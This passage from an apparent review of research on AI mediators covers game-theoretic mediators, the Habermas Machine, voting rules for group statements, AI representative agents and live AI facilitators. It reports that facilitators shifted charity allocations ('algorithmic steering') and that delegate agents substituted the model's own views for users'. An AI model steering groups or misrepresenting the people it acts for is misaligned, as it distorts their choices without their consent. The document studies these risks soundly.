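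McAleer and colleagues compared the two mediators in simulations with learning agents. In games with random payoffs, the mediators did about equally well with two players and two actions each, but the Punishing Mediator did worse as the number of players or actions grew. In Cleanup, a game in which two agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, the agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time but never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator.

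The most informative test used restaurant ratings from the review site Yelp. Simulated diners chose among 300 restaurants, each with room for one to ten people. When the Pareto Mediator had accurate information about what the diners wanted, it did almost as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a table. McAleer and colleagues then gave the diners strong private tastes that the ratings didn't reveal. The planner now often sent people to places they disliked. The Pareto Mediator did much better because diners could refuse, and they still did better with it than with no mediator.

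This is a good argument for a right to refuse, and it doesn't depend on valuing freedom for its own sake. People know things about themselves that a mediator doesn't, and refusing lets them act on that knowledge. But the simulated diners learned when to refuse by playing the same game many times. Someone who delegates a single important decision, such as a divorce settlement, may discover the mediator's mistake only afterwards.

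### Choosing leaders for fairness

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) makes fairness the mediator's goal. The mediator only decides which agent leads at each stage of a game. The leader moves first and the others respond, which usually gives the leader an advantage. The mediator tries to maximise the total reward of whichever agent ends up worst off (a maximin goal).

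In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader who cooperates gets 2 points and the follower gets 1. A leader who defects gets 3 and the follower loses 2. The mediator tracks what everyone has earned and can choose fair leaders again, so a selfish leader risks losing the role. This incentive disappears in the last round, when there is no future role to lose, so the mediator also threatens to move points between agents at the end of the game.

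In games with two and four agents, the worst-off agent received more under this mediator than under a fixed leader, alternating leaders or a vote among the agents. The mediator reached the best possible result in a version of Chicken and came close in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without the threat of a final transfer, some agents defected at the end.

Despite its name, this system is closer to a planner, since it sets the order of play and can change rewards but never acts on an agent's behalf. The agents cannot refuse its choice of leader. The goal that Dodwadmath and Maghsudi gave the mediator protects the worst-off agent, who would lose that protection if a designer replaced that goal.

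### Language models that propose their own mediators

In all these studies, researchers chose the mediator's goal or rules. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, let the participants choose. The participants were six language models, each instructed to maximise its own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played four social dilemmas:

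- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- A public goods game for three players, like the shared fund above but with a multiplier of 1.5.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, and both end up at 2.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

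Each model first proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would play for its delegators, depending on how many there were. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each model saw the winning proposal and decided whether to delegate or act alone.

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with three other ways of supporting cooperation. Under repetition, the same players met repeatedly. Under reputation, players met new partners and could see how those partners had behaved. Under contracts, players proposed and voted on payments for particular actions, and the payments took effect only if everyone signed. Each score below is the mean across the four games, with 0 for everyone defecting and 1 for everyone cooperating. The second column shows the results of simulating users switching to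 the models that earned more.

| | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that nearly all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, so the differences in scores come from how well the models used them. Under mediation, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3-30B is small, so the average of 0.70 probably understates what current models would achieve.

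Contracts had the highest average but spread the gains less evenly. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other players were paying it. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. That figure varied a lot between runs, but it shows that a participant can agree to a deal and still end up worse off than without one.

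The experiment is good evidence that capable models can design a workable mediator and agree to use it, but it can't show whether they would design a fair one. Tewolde and colleagues required each mediator to play the same action for all its delegators, so no model could propose one that cooperated for Column and defected for Row.

### When the option to refuse protects people

How much protection refusal gives Column depends on what Column gets by refusing. Suppose a designer wants to favour Row as much as possible without driving Column away. The table shows the limit of what the designer can do in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

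| Column's points from refusing | How often the mediator can defect for Row | Row gets | Column gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 67% | 3.67 | 1 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.33 | 2 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 0% | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |

In every row, Column ends up with no more than its outside option. A better outside option therefore helps Column even if Column never uses it. A penalty for leaving has the opposite effect. If Column would get 1 point outside but loses 1 point by leaving, the designer can take everything. The penalty might be a fee or the loss of a driver's saved routes, or it might come from a rule like the one in the two-round game that makes people delegate for a long period or not at all.

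The mediator also helps determine the outside option. Column gets only 1 point by refusing because the mediator then defects for Row. If it cooperated for Row, Column could refuse, defect and get 4, and nobody would have a reason to delegate. Both mediators depend on the threat to defect, the fair one to produce cooperation and the biased one to keep Column in an unequal arrangement, so banning the threat would stop both from working.

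A rival mediator doesn't necessarily help. Suppose Column switches to a fair mediator while Row stays with the biased one. Each mediator then acts for only one player and defects, so both players get 1 point. Column gets 3 points only if Row switches too. Once Column had left, Row would go from 1 point to 3 by following. But Row has no reason to agree beforehand to switch together, because it gets 3.6 points while both use the biased mediator.

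Column has more power if it can bargain before anyone delegates. If Column refuses the biased mediator, it loses only 0.2 points while Row loses 2.6, so Row has a strong reason to offer better terms if it believes Column might refuse. A single driver among 1,000 has no such power, because one person leaving has little effect on the app. Drivers would have to organise, or get a vote on the app's rules, like the vote the language models had. Even then, a majority could vote for a mediator that favoured its own members. Requiring the mediator to treat all delegators alike would prevent this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no matter how poor Column's alternatives were. This rule is less reliable when people's circumstances differ, since the same route can suit one driver and make another late for work.

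## Mediators that write statements a group can agree on

The mediators described so far choose between actions that everyone knows in advance. A group that has to agree on a policy often has no fixed list of options, and nobody may have suggested the option that most people could accept. Language models can write new options, so researchers have built mediators that read people's opinions and draft a statement for the group to endorse.

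### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the best-known of these systems. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to each other. Each deals privately with the machine, in a process that takes about 15 minutes per question:

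1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the candidates, given what that person wrote.
4. The machine combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners, typically four.
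5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's choice.
6. Each person writes a critique of the chosen statement.
7. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
8. Each person says whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. Suppose five people are discussing a bridge toll. Statement X proposes a toll for everyone, Y a toll with exemptions for night workers, and Z no toll.

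| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana, Ben and Cal** | X | Y | Z |
| **Dee and Eve** | Z | Y | X |

X beats both Y and Z by three votes to two. A statement that beats all the others wins, so the group gets X.

Sometimes the majorities form a cycle. Suppose that in a group of seven, three people rank the statements X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 5 to 2, Y beats Z by 5 to 2, and Z beats X by 4 to 3. The Schulze method resolves the cycle by comparing chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the number of votes behind its weakest win. X has a chain to Z through Y in which every win has 5 votes, while Z's win over X has only 4, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y, because X's direct win has 5 votes and Y's only chain back to X includes Z's 4-vote win, so X wins overall. Tessler and colleagues chose this method partly because it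 keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

An earlier version of the system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), also generated 16 candidates, but it predicted how strongly each person would agree with each one and picked the candidate that scored highest on a welfare function, such as the average or the minimum. This requires one person's strength of agreement to be comparable with another's, which Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity. Rankings don't need that assumption. They ignore how much each person has at stake, but they also prevent anyone from gaining influence just by claiming to feel very strongly.

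### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after an adjustment for their greater length. The comparison covered only first drafts, because it left out the critique stage, and the human mediators were amateurs.

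Another 155 people, who had not taken part, judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the paper's one-page summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

Critiques improved the statements. In three more sets of groups, with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have just liked whichever statement came last, so Tessler and colleagues showed revisions written with and without access to the critiques to 245 other people, who ranked the ones that used the critiques higher.

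The groups also became less divided. Before and after the session, participants said how far they agreed with a plain position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, and in the first set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change among 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the effect. Any kind of mediator might produce it, however, because in the comparison with human mediators, opinions converged similarly in the rounds that the human won.

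This movement was more often towards the majority than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the initial minority grew in 20 to 26%.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without the expert evidence a real assembly would hear. Endorsement of the statements was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and agreement rose again. On five of the nine questions, separate groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Good arguments could explain this, but so could a slant in the machine's writing. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the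 statements and the direction in which people moved.

To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in determining where each statement fell. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, almost exactly their share. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because the first statements leaned towards the majority and so gave the minority more to criticise.

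This is encouraging, but it is an average over many groups, so some minorities may have had hardly any influence. The measure is also rough, since a text's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in the positions people had reported. It also can't measure whether a statement includes the minority's reasons.

### Candidates, predictions and counting

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) considers fairness separately for each of the mediator's three components. The model that writes the candidate statements should cover the group's range of views, the reward model should be equally accurate for everyone, and the voting rule should combine the rankings fairly.

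The first part matters because no voting rule can select a statement that nobody has written. If the model never drafts the toll with exemptions, the group can only choose between a toll for everyone and no toll. The original machine had no method for varying its candidates beyond avoiding exact duplicates. When Bakker and colleagues tested different welfare functions in the 2022 system, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest level of agreement. This may be because the 16 candidates were so similar that every function picked much the same statement.

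An error in the reward model can make a fair count select the wrong statement. Suppose Cal actually ranks Y first, then X, then Z. Y should then win, since it beats both X and Z by three votes to two. But if the reward model wrongly predicts that Cal's ranking is X, Y, Z, the machine counts the rankings in the table above and selects X, even though it gives every predicted ballot equal weight and follows the voting rule correctly.

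The participants' own vote only partly protects them from this, because they see only the statements that won the simulated elections. If the model mispredicts Cal's preferences in the same way each time, a statement like Y may never reach the group. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large group, but consistent errors about one kind of person don't. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. They suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings, or asking more questions when the model is unsure. They also warn that some participants may misstate their opinions to sway the result. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because the statements didn't affect any real decisions.

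The third part is the count. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground because it lets a bare majority override everyone else. In the toll example, the method picks X, which two of the five people rank last, even though nobody ranks Y last.

They propose a standard called the proportional veto core, from the economist Hervé Moulin. A statement meets the standard if no coalition can block it. A coalition with a share t of the participants can block a statement when its members all prefer more than 1 − t of the candidates to it. Dee and Eve are 40% of the group, so they need more than 60% of the candidates. They both prefer Y and Z, two thirds of the candidates, to X, so they can block X. Ana, Ben and Cal need more than 40%, and they can block Z because they all prefer X and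 Y to it. No coalition can block Y, so only Y meets the standard.

A simple procedure finds such statements. The system generates a large sample of statements, then picks people at random one at a time and deletes each person's least favourite of those remaining, until one is left. Chooi and colleagues proved that the remaining statement very probably meets a slightly relaxed version of the standard. The sample size needed depends on how much they relax the standard, not on the number of people, so the method could work for a whole country.

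The guarantee still depends on who writes the candidate statements. If the model had produced three versions of X along with one Y and one Z, Dee and Eve would prefer only 40% of the candidates to any version of X, so they could no longer block it. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants would have to find the source of the statements broadly acceptable.

### Several statements, or a coalition around one

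A single statement may not be able to represent a deeply divided group. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore developed a method that produces a set of statements, with a mathematical guarantee that the set is representative. Suppose there are n people and k statements. The set satisfies "balanced justified representation" if there is a way to assign everyone to one statement, with n/k people for each (rounded up or down), so that no coalition of people meets all three of these conditions:

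- It has at least n/k members.
- There is some possible statement, written or not, that all of them would rate at θ or higher.
- All of them rate their assigned statement below θ.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If any 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5 out of 6, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate 5 or higher. The other 19 could still be unhappy, so the guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger version, which would rule out any change that made everyone in such a group better off, is sometimes impossible.

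The equal group sizes stop a small faction from filling the set. Suppose 80 of the 100 people support a policy and 20 oppose it. If the set had one statement in favour and four against, everyone would find a statement they agreed with, but the set would give a very misleading picture of opinion. Balanced representation rules this out because 60 supporters would be represented by statements against the policy. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), makes a similar argument for keeping the balance requirement.

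To build the set, the system looks for a statement and a group of 20 people for which the lowest rating anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It assigns the statement to those people, sets them aside and repeats the search with the other 80. Fish and colleagues proved that this always meets the guarantee if the language model finds the best possible statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. For views on abortion, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and when two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The proof therefore doesn't cover the real system, which needs testing.

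In their test, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and the system produced five statements. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched each person to one statement, with the same number of people for each. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". That is impressive on such a divisive subject. But the statements only describe what people think, and a legislature that has to pass one abortion law would still have to choose among those views.

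*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a way to gradually build majority support for a single text, such as a community's constitution. Each person starts as a coalition of one, with their ideal text. A mediator repeatedly picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise between their texts, giving more weight to the larger coalition. Members generally accept if the compromise is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

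In simulations, this process reached texts with majority support. Briman and colleagues didn't test it with people, and they assumed that the mediator knows everyone's ideal text. Under the default stopping rule, nearly half the community may have no part in the final compromise. The designer can require a larger majority or full consensus instead, which would protect more people but make agreement harder to reach.

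### Deliberation with thousands of people

The political scientist James Fishkin described a "trilemma" between the democratic goals of political equality, wide participation and careful deliberation. A national vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but people may give the question little thought. A citizens' assembly gives a few people time to think and an equal say, but leaves out everyone else. Online forums are open to all and can contain real discussion, but organised or confident people may dominate them.

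Tessler, Evans and colleagues think AI mediation could ease the trilemma, because a model can read far more opinions than a human mediator. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that each extra participant costs little once the system exists. But a summary of 1,000 opinions is hard to check, because someone would have to read them all to know whether the model had invented a view or left one out.

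*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models tended to under-represent minority positions when summarising people's opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own view and judged how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these judgements and used it to score summaries from 18 language models. The small model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's own judgements, so the finding about minority positions is plausible but not precise. General-purpose language models did worse as judges, with correlations of at most 0.4. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but having one AI system check another isn't yet an obvious solution.

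Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing the work into pieces that people can check. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would look for agreement among the tables in each of ten clusters, then among the clusters. People at each table could compare their table's statement with what they had written.

This would make errors easier to find, but it could also distort the result. In the worst case, where a bare majority controls the text at every level, 216 of 1,000 people could determine the final statement (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters). A minority of 10%, spread evenly, would have one person per table, and its views might disappear from the text in the first round. A mediator that gives minorities their proper weight would reduce both problems, but researchers would need to test it at every level.

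### Habermolt and AI representatives

Even with a mediator, people have to find time to write, read and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where an AI agent can do this for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion for the user, propose group statements and rank other agents' proposals. The site uses the Schulze method to choose the winning statement, and updates the result whenever a user corrects their agent. At the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations.

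The agents seem to have represented their users rather loosely. Opinions they wrote without consulting the user were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is tentative, but it fits the suspicion that agents fill gaps in their notes with the model's own views.

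*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) found a similar lack of variety in 1,320 simulated discussions among AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' starting views were about a third as diverse as the human participants'. In a small follow-up, agents with personas based on real survey answers started out more diverse than people, but still didn't change their views the way human assemblies do.

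As a safeguard, Habermolt lets users correct anything their agent does, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. If people delegate because they lack time, many will also lack the time to check. Correcting an agent's notes affects its future opinions but not its old ones, so a user who finds a mistake has more work to do if the agent has been more active.

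### Whether agreement on wording is agreement

A mediator that seeks approval has an incentive to write statements too vague to reject. In a randomly chosen example that Bakker and colleagues published from their 2022 system, three people discussed speed limits. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another wanted lower limits in built-up areas, and the third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement and more education about driving too fast. It didn't propose a lower limit anywhere, although two of the three people had asked for one.

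Tessler, Evans and colleagues expect this danger to grow with the size and diversity of the group. Low and colleagues looked for a trade-off between representing the agents' views and giving policymakers something they can act on. They compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten of Habermolt's discussions, with two language models as judges. The site's own method ranked first for representativeness but scored 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on the result, while a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges differed on how much less representative the specific statement was. Against a standard summary, it won 26% of decisive comparisons under one judge and 87% under the other, while the site's method won 62% and 93%. A trade-off probably exists, but it could be large or small.

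Flechtner's more basic objection to the Habermas Machine is that high ratings can't show whether participants worked through their differences or the machine found wording that everyone could tolerate. Flechtner would instead measure whether people come to share an understanding of what the disagreement is about, even if they still disagree. The Deliberative Reason Index is one such measure. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies. For each pair of participants, the correlation between their ratings is compared with the correlation between their rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between these two correlations, so it is high when pairs agree about the policies roughly as much as they agree about the considerations.

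A related objection is that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. A discussion may have succeeded even if people still disagree, as long as they understand better why they do.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can set out where people differ, and they may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Vague wording can't fully explain the results, because participants' answers also moved closer together on plain questions about taxes or prisons, which the machine hadn't written. But the change of about 8 points was modest, and the researchers measured it straight after the discussion. Nobody in these experiments had to live under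 a policy based on the statement, which would be a much harder test of whether they had agreed.

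## Experiments with live facilitation and dispute mediation

People who use the Habermas Machine write to the machine, not to each other. A facilitator is a mediator that joins a live discussion, so it has to decide when to speak and whom to address as well as what to write. Researchers have recently tested AI facilitators with hundreds of small groups, and AI mediators in an angry dispute between a buyer and a seller.

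### Dividing $7,200 among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 879 participants (846 individuals, since a few took part twice). Groups of three helped to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities, considering three charities in each of three rounds. In each round, each person privately divided a budget, discussed it with the others by text for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the final donations, so people had a reason to reach agreement as well as to argue for their favourite charity.

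In the first experiment, 68 groups had a different model as facilitator in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini, all small, fast models from 2025. In the second, 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini, which had different instructions in each. The "summarising" facilitator recapped people's views and pointed out where they agreed. The "principles" facilitator stepped in when it found specific problems, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing without giving reasons.

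Parisi and colleagues measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how far people disagree about each charity with how far their numbers would differ if matched at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

On the rescaled agreement measure, identical allocations score 100 and chance-level agreement scores 25. A group of three scores 33 if two members give 50% to charity A and 25% each to B and C, while the third gives 50% to B and 25% each to A and C.

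The table gives averages from the second experiment, with standard errors in brackets where reported.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus during a round | 28.9 (2.2) | 31.8 (2.0) | 26.4 (2.0) |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 (0.4) | 14.0 (0.4) | 14.0 (0.4) |
| Words from the three people | 134 (4) | 128 (4) | 132 (4) |
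| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 (6) | 120 (5) |
| Variance in messages per person | 2.22 (0.19) | 2.39 (0.25) | 2.14 (0.23) |

Neither facilitator changed consensus significantly. Consensus rose less on average under the principles facilitator than with no facilitator, although the paper describes the effects as consistently positive. Consensus had little room to improve, since at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement. A facilitator might do more for groups with a serious conflict to resolve.

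People still preferred having a facilitator when they compared the three rounds at the end (p < 0.001). Those who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer the unfacilitated round. In the first experiment, participants liked Haiku least, although its groups had the largest average rise in consensus (27.9 points, against 26.2 for Gemini and 17.3 for GPT-5 mini, with standard errors of about 4). That experiment had no unfacilitated rounds, so it can't show whether any of the three models helped.

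### Did the facilitators steer the groups?

The facilitators did affect where the money went. Parisi and colleagues compared each charity's average share after discussion with its share in unfacilitated rounds. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less under the principles facilitator and 3.8 points less under the summarising one (p < 0.001). With three charities in a round, the average share is 33%, so these are substantial changes.

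The comparisons of consensus and preference were planned. Parisi and colleagues call their analyses of steering and conversation exploratory, because they hadn't chosen the sample size to detect such effects. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 chances to find a difference. A result with p < 0.001 would still be significant after correcting for 18 comparisons, provided the test allowed for the tendency of three people who have just talked to give similar answers. They also report that Gemini raised an animal-welfare charity's share in the first experiment, but only the second experiment had unfacilitated groups available for comparison.

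Parisi and colleagues suggest, from reading transcripts, that facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. If one person suggests giving a charity 10% and the facilitator includes the figure in a recap, the others may start adjusting from 10%. The summarising facilitator had instructions not to suggest allocations, but it could have had this effect without breaking them.

They call the shift "algorithmic steering". Every group went through all three conditions in random order, so the facilitator probably caused it. But steering in the stricter sense is a change that comes from the system rather than the participants' own aims, and the experiment can't separate the two. A facilitator's questions might have led people to reconsider a charity they had first supported without much thought. Nobody has shown that the groups moved away from what they would endorse on reflection,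 or that anyone intended the shift. The result still matters because a designer who checked only consensus and satisfaction would have missed the shift.

The final allocations don't fully show what people wanted, because groups gained influence by agreeing. Someone who privately favoured the Global Fund for Women had a reason to match the others' lower figure. A better test would be to have participants divide the same money again a week later, in private, with information about the charities and no reward for agreement. If the fund's share rose again among people who had worked with a facilitator, they probably hadn't endorsed the shift. If it stayed low, the influence could still be unwanted, so researchers could tell them about the facilitator's effect and ask whether they wanted to change their answer.

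Researchers could test the explanation about repeated proposals by having the facilitator repeat a randomly chosen person's figures. If the explanation is right, money should move towards whichever proposal the facilitator repeated. Any intent to steer the group would be the designer's, so evidence for it has to come from the designer's instructions, training data or decisions. The facilitators' published instructions in this study are to help the group agree, and they don't favour any charity. An experimenter could also secretly instruct some facilitators to favour one charity, to see what intentional steering looks like and whether participants notice it.

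Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used part of such a design in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They recorded people's opinions on a policy at the start, after a seven-minute preparation period and after a discussion in groups of three. Some of the 391 groups prepared by talking to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and assumptions, some by writing down their thoughts alone, and some by watching an unrelated video. During preparation, 30.1% of the chatbot's users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end, opinions had moved in the same direction and about equally far in all three conditions. This is good evidence that the chatbot didn't strongly shift average opinion on the three policies tested, though it doesn't rule out opposite shifts that cancelled out.

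The chatbot also improved the quality of discussion by about 0.3 standard deviations, mainly in groups that disagreed. But the same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards arguments it helped to shape. Li and colleagues checked them against another model's scores and a sample of human judgements.

Some facilitators openly influence the content of a discussion. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that looked for missing arguments and added them. The bot widened the range of arguments people made, and telling them it was an AI made no significant difference. Disclosure is worth having, but it may do little to reduce a facilitator's influence.

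### Feeling included and taking part

Participants in the charity experiment often praised the facilitators for including everyone. Inclusion was the second most common reason for preferring each facilitator, after recaps for the summarising one and good questions for the principles one. Yet the variance in how many messages each person sent barely changed, even with the principles facilitator, which had instructions to make room for quiet people and flagged uneven participation 277 times in 225 discussions. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

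That name is partly justified. Counting messages misses some of what people mean by inclusion. If a quiet person makes one good point and the facilitator gets the others to discuss it, that person has more of a voice without sending more messages. But in the ratings they gave after every round, people didn't report feeling more heard either. The comments about inclusiveness came from people explaining why they had liked a facilitator, so they don't represent everybody. The paper also claims that people trusted the process more when facilitators influenced the outcome most, but its questionnaire had no question about trust.

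Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found almost the reverse. Participation widened, but people didn't notice. They gave 281 groups of five a "hidden profile" task, in which each person has some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the best option only by combining them. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three imaginary cities for a sporting event. The combined facts favoured Eldoron, but each person's own facts favoured Myloria. Each group had either no facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator.

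Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of GPT-4o's groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups and 47% of those with a human facilitator. The test for an increase in facts was planned and gave a clear result (p < 0.001), while the finding on full participation was exploratory and only just significant (p = 0.044). A likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed individuals in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25%. Some people appreciated the prompting and others felt singled out. Average ratings of how far people had been able to contribute were about the same in every condition.

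Participants in this study tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just experienced, including none. People in the charity experiment may therefore have preferred a facilitator partly because they had tried one.

### Do groups make better decisions?

Sharing more facts didn't help the groups in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment choose well. Groups chose Eldoron, the best option, 23% of the time with GPT-4o as facilitator and 31% of the time with no facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Facts about Myloria were more strongly associated with the groups' choices than facts about Eldoron, which suggests that people stuck to their first impressions even after hearing evidence against them.

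*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. In its experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 unaided groups (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) where a facilitator wrote to the whole group. The figure was also 26 of 46 when each member had a private facilitator. The facilitators didn't know which candidate was best. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.022 for each kind of facilitator), but its size is uncertain. The odds of success were 2.7 times higher with a facilitator (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). The researchers excluded 48 groups under rules they had set in advance, mostly because somebody hadn't cast a final vote.

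Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict:

- Córdova and colleagues used GPT-5, a newer model, and it wrote only when it judged that a message would help. GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds, in messages averaging 79 words.
- GPT-5 could argue for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. GPT-4o mainly collected and organised information.
- The hiring task was probably easier, because the members' private information pointed to different candidates. In the city task, everyone started out favouring the same wrong answer.
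- Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members were right, while Alsobay and colleagues counted the majority's choice.

The last difference matters because facilitation also made groups much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may have come from persuading a third member when two were already right. Such persuasion is useful in a task where everyone wants the right answer and earns a bonus for finding it together. It would be less welcome in a political discussion, where the third person may have a good reason to disagree.

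In this study, the number of words each person contributed varied about as much with a facilitator as without one. But groups with a shared facilitator revealed more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. Together with Alsobay and colleagues' results, this suggests that facilitators are better at drawing out missing information than at getting people to talk equally.

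### Mediating a dispute

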